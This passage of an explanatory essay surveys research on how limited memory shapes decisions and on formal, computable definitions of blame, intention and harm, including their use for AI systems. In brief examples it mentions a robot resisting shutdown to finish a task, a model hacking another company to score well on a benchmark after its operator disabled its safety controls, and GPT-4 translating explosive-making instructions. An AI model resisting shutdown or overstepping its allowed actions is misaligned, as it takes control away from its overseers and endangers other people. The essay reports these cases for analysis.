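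They argue that the strategy also resembles human behaviour. The gambler starts out too optimistic, reacts more strongly to bad results than to good ones, and may stay with a "lucky" machine long after it has stopped paying well. Lowering the thresholds to reduce the number of states strengthens the last two tendencies.

### Does limited memory explain the biases?

Wilson's result gives a better reason than Liu and Halpern's to connect memory with bias. In Wilson's problem, the biases follow from making the best use of N states. Liu and Halpern built optimism and quick rejection into their strategy, partly because people behave that way. Their other strategy, an elimination tournament, needs slightly fewer states, performs slightly better and treats both machines alike, so limited memory is no reason to prefer the more human strategy. They prefer the human one partly because the tournament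 makes the gambler switch machines after every play, which is tiresome if the machines are at opposite ends of a casino. That is a good reason, but it is unrelated to memory. They also point out that 17 bits are enough to encode 115,000 states, which a brain should have no trouble storing. If so, memory is unlikely to be what limits people in this problem.

In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, Liu and Halpern (2023) compared automata directly with people. In their game, a poacher and a ranger each choose a site in every round, and both know how likely a rhino is to be at each one. The poacher gains a point for catching a rhino and loses one for being caught. In simulations, automata with enough memory learned to play the Nash equilibrium. Those with less memory came closer to "probability matching", which means visiting each site in proportion to the chance of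 finding a rhino there.

They then had 94 people play the poacher for 100 rounds against an automaton. Most players tended to match probabilities. An automaton with a memory size of 2 that gave extra weight to being caught best approximated one group of players, and one with a memory size of 10 and no extra weight best approximated a more strategic group. Liu and Halpern set aside a third group, who chose sites evenly or stuck to one, suspecting that these players often just wanted to finish quickly.

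The experiment did not vary how much the players had to remember, so it can't show that memory caused their behaviour. In the simulations, matching probabilities and giving extra weight to being caught often raised the poacher's payoff against rangers who adapted to the poacher, so even a player with a perfect memory might behave this way.

Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, varied how much people had to keep track of. People repeatedly chose between two options. Whichever they tried first always paid 65 points, while the other paid a fixed amount that was equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100. The best plan was to try the second option right after the first and go back only if it paid 0. This takes four states, or three for someone who starts every game with the same option. In one version, people had to keep track of their choices and payoffs themselves, and the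 software shuffled the keys and the layout to make this harder. In the other, the screen showed the payoff of each option they had tried.

The display raised the share of people who used the best plan from 35% to 72%. Confusion about the rules doesn't explain the difference, since the share also rose from 50% to 85% among people who made at most one mistake in a quiz on the instructions. Within that group, 75% of those who used the best plan without the display chose the three-state version, compared with 21% of those with the display. People seem to avoid extra states when a simpler plan pays just as well.

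This is good evidence that the number of states affects how people decide, but it fits a penalty for each state at least as well as a fixed limit. Halpern and colleagues had already noted that the two approaches are closely related, since a suitable penalty can lead an agent to choose an automaton of a particular size. The experiment did not test whether people polarise or give too much weight to first impressions, so Wilson's explanation of those biases still needs a separate test.

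It is also unclear whether memory is what people are short of. Banovetz and Oprea cite an earlier experiment in which Oprea measured how much people would pay to avoid carrying out various procedures. Letting them see the full history of past events did not change the amount. They also paid less to avoid states that only kept count than to avoid states with different instructions. The main burden seems to be keeping track of several rules rather than remembering what happened. If that also holds for weighing evidence, a short summary of where the evidence stands might help a juror more than a full transcript.

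## Defining blame, intention and harm

Agents with limited time or memory sometimes make choices that hurt people. How far they are to blame depends on what they believed, what else they could have done and how much they would have had to give up to do it. In his later work, Halpern and several co-authors tried to define blame, intention and harm precisely enough for a machine to compute them.

### Causal models

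All these definitions start from a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that say how each variable depends on the others. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, then at MIT, give a simple example in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, for which Halpern thanked Open Philanthropy among other funders. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. Billy was ready to throw his own rock if she didn't. The model has three variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

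- ST: Suzy throws.
- BT: Billy throws. BT = 1 − ST.
- BS: the bottle shatters. BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1.

Setting ST to 0 and solving the other equations shows what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown. Billy would have thrown, and the bottle would have shattered anyway. By this test Suzy's throw made no difference, although it clearly broke the bottle. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl dealt with such cases by allowing some variables to be held at their actual values. Billy didn't actually throw, so BT can be held at 0. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

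### Degree of blameworthiness

Causing a bad outcome isn't enough for blame, because the agent may not have foreseen it or may have had no reasonable alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare the agent's action, a, with each alternative, a′. They first ask how much less likely the alternative would have made the outcome φ, according to the agent's beliefs before acting:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

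They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the agent more. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is:

db = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, which can include effort, time, distress and danger. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of db across all alternatives.

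In one of their cases, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths. For the sixth, the degree of blameworthiness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if pulling the lever has no cost. When N is 100, the degree falls to 0.8 × 70/100 = 0.56 if pulling the lever would break the agent's arm, at a cost of 30, and to 0.04 if it would probably kill the agent, at a cost of 95.

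The agent's own beliefs are not always the right ones to use. A drunk driver may think driving is safe, and a doctor may not have read the warnings about a drug. In such cases, the formula can be used with the beliefs the agent should have had. But someone has to decide what those are, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree.

Cases where the outcome was certain anyway are harder. Two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. If each was sure that the other would shoot, δ is 0 for both, so neither is blameworthy. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, adds that after minimising the probability of the outcome, an agent should, if possible, minimise the probability of causing it. Each sniper could have avoided causing the death by not shooting, so both are responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can still criticise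 the snipers for what they caused and intended, but they treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility and don't propose a way to combine them.

### Intention

Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an outcome as intended if the agent would not have bothered to act had the outcome been certain anyway. Their full test has three steps:

1. Fix one or more outcomes at the values that the action would give them.
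2. Check whether some alternative is now at least as good for the agent as the action. If so, and if fixing only some of those outcomes would not have been enough, the agent intends to affect them.
3. Among the values that the agent thinks possible, the intended one has the highest expected utility. A surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect the patient's survival, but did not intend the death.

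For example, a trolley is about to kill five people, and an agent pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it kills one man. Suppose each death has a utility of −1 and pulling the lever has a utility of −0.1. Pulling it then gives −1.1, and doing nothing gives −5. If the five were certain to survive either way, doing nothing would give 0 and the agent would not pull the lever, so the agent intended to save them. If the man were certain to die either way, doing nothing would give −6 and the agent would still pull the lever, so the agent did not intend his death.

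Whether an agent intended a harm can depend on how the modeller describes the situation. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, the agent intended to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intended to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. That is reasonable when judging a person, but a company could choose a model that makes its machine's intentions look better.

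Whether someone intends an outcome also depends on which alternatives the modeller considers. For example, a man might take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend instead of one that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues found two faults in the third step. It can count an outcome as intended even when the agent can't influence it, and it can miss the agent's actual reason for acting. Suppose a video app benefits when people keep watching, and most of all when someone falls asleep with the app running. The app can't make anyone fall asleep, yet under the 2018 definition this is the only outcome it intends, because it is the best possible one. The viewing that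 the app causes by recommending addictive videos doesn't count as intended. Ward and colleagues instead count an outcome as intended only in the circumstances where securing it gave the agent a reason to act. They proved that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes according to its own model of the world.

Their definition of intention includes steps towards a goal, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to finish fetching coffee intends to stay on. They also offer a version that doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. Other researchers had trained an agent in the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When a coin was placed directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept going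 right, so it had not intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried this on GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, but more likely the added sentence made the request more suspicious. The test works only if the experimenter can guarantee an outcome without changing anything else that matters to the agent, which is difficult with a language model.

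Some learning systems repeat actions that earned rewards, without a model of what those actions do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even these systems can meet a legal definition of intent, but concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), researchers still have no agreed formal definition of intention.

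*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) covers the people behind an AI system and judges each party by what it knew or should have known. In one example, an operator disables a model's safety controls and tells it only to score well on a security benchmark, and the model hacks another company to do so. By Ward and colleagues' test, the model intended the hack if it would not have carried it out had a good score been guaranteed anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would also apply to the operator, whose blame would depend on how much leaving the controls on would have reduced the chance of a hack, given what the operator should have believed, and on the cost of leaving them on.

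### Blame in groups

A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and therefore does so too. If any one of them had held back, the probability of the fish dying out would hardly have changed, so each has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0, although together they destroyed the fishery.

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Meir Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same formula to the whole group. They compare what happened with what the group could have arranged, and count the effort of coordinating as part of the burden of the alternative. The group is very blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, but much less so if no two of them speak the same language.

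They divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. If the members joined one at a time in a random order, each member's share would be the average amount by which their arrival raised the group's blameworthiness. If the group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.9 and the 100 fishermen are interchangeable, each gets 0.009. This is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, the shares don't depend on the members' names, and a member who contributes more to every possible group never gets less blame.

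In a longer example, a committee of seven needs four yes votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees is good. One member votes no, believing that each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes, which gives the bill about a 46% chance of failing. If all seven had pressured one another, at a total cost of 700, that chance would have fallen to about 0.2%. Friedenberg and Halpern's figures imply that N is 5,000, so the group's degree of blame is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000, or 0.39. The member's share is 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.12 if it would have cost 500.

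The hard part is estimating the cost of coordination. Friedenberg and Halpern think that modelling every way the fishermen might have organised themselves could be impossible, so they assign a cost directly to each result the group could have achieved. The final number is only as reliable as those estimates. They also note an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared group responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients, none of which has a definite share of it.

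Researchers now face the same problem with groups of AI agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual players in systems that involve chance. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing failures, uses a legal test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. It also treats an agent's failure to carry out a duty as a possible cause, and is meant to avoid blaming an agent just for being conspicuous.

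### Harm

Blameworthiness concerns how an agent affected the chance of an outcome, but not whether the outcome left anyone worse off. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add a utility for each outcome and a default utility, which is roughly how well off the person could normally expect to be. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
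2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A diner who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than if the diner had tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default includes a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects tips, the default doesn't include one, so the diner only fails to benefit the waiter. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about, but it is less of an advantage for a machine, because someone still has to supply the default value.

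The choice of model also affects what counts as harm. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and slightly injures its passenger, Bob. A collision would have injured him much more. If the default is no injury, the car harmed Bob. But Beckers and colleagues define a narrower category, "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have been worse for him. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that it could have alerted him and he would have steered to safety. If he is right and the model includes this option, the car did strictly harm him.

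Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. Leaving out background conditions, the harm done by action a with outcome y is:

h = Σ Pr(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, U is its utility to the person affected, and the sum is over all such outcomes. For example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. With no treatment as the default, the first drug's expected harm is 0 and the second's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because one patient in ten dies from the second drug but would have lived without it.

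The two definitions give different results in the case of a drowning soldier. An officer has a duty to rescue him, but two enemy snipers are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues treat attempting the rescue as the default action. The soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted it, so by their definition the officer did not harm him.

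Beckers and colleagues' definition gives the opposite answer. The second sniper clearly harmed the soldier, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead. The definition also allows the first sniper's behaviour to be held fixed, even though a rescue attempt would have made that sniper shoot. If the officer attempts a rescue and the first sniper still doesn't shoot, the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction counts as causing his death and harming him.

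This is a good objection, but the same device gives the right answer about Suzy and Billy, and Richens and colleagues need something similar. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so, Alice does no harm under their basic formula, because Bob would have lost his property anyway. They get the intuitive answer, that Alice harmed Bob, by ignoring the effect of her action on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose which effects to ignore. Richens and colleagues reply that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous until someone makes that choice. They are probably right, but a machine that has to act on the answer would need a rule for choosing.

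The definitions also differ in how much computation they need. The time needed to calculate a degree of blameworthiness grows only moderately with the number of actions and situations that the agent considers possible. Testing for harm can require trying every combination of variables that might stay fixed, which means about a million combinations for 20 variables and about a million billion for 50. This is a serious disadvantage for an agent with limited time. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough to test. Richens and colleagues disagree, pointing out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

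In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend their definition to uncertainty, groups of people and amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues object that the definition compares each action with the best one available. It therefore counts even the first drug as harmful, because 16% of patients die after taking it but would have lived with the second.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls Beckers and colleagues' yes-or-no definition of harm an appealing starting point for a safety specification, a formal statement of what an AI system must not do. Developers would then use a model of the world to check whether the system meets the specification. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead defines the harm that an AI system would expect from a decision according to its own internal model. A system with a mistaken model might therefore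 expect no harm from an action that is harmful according to the developers' model.
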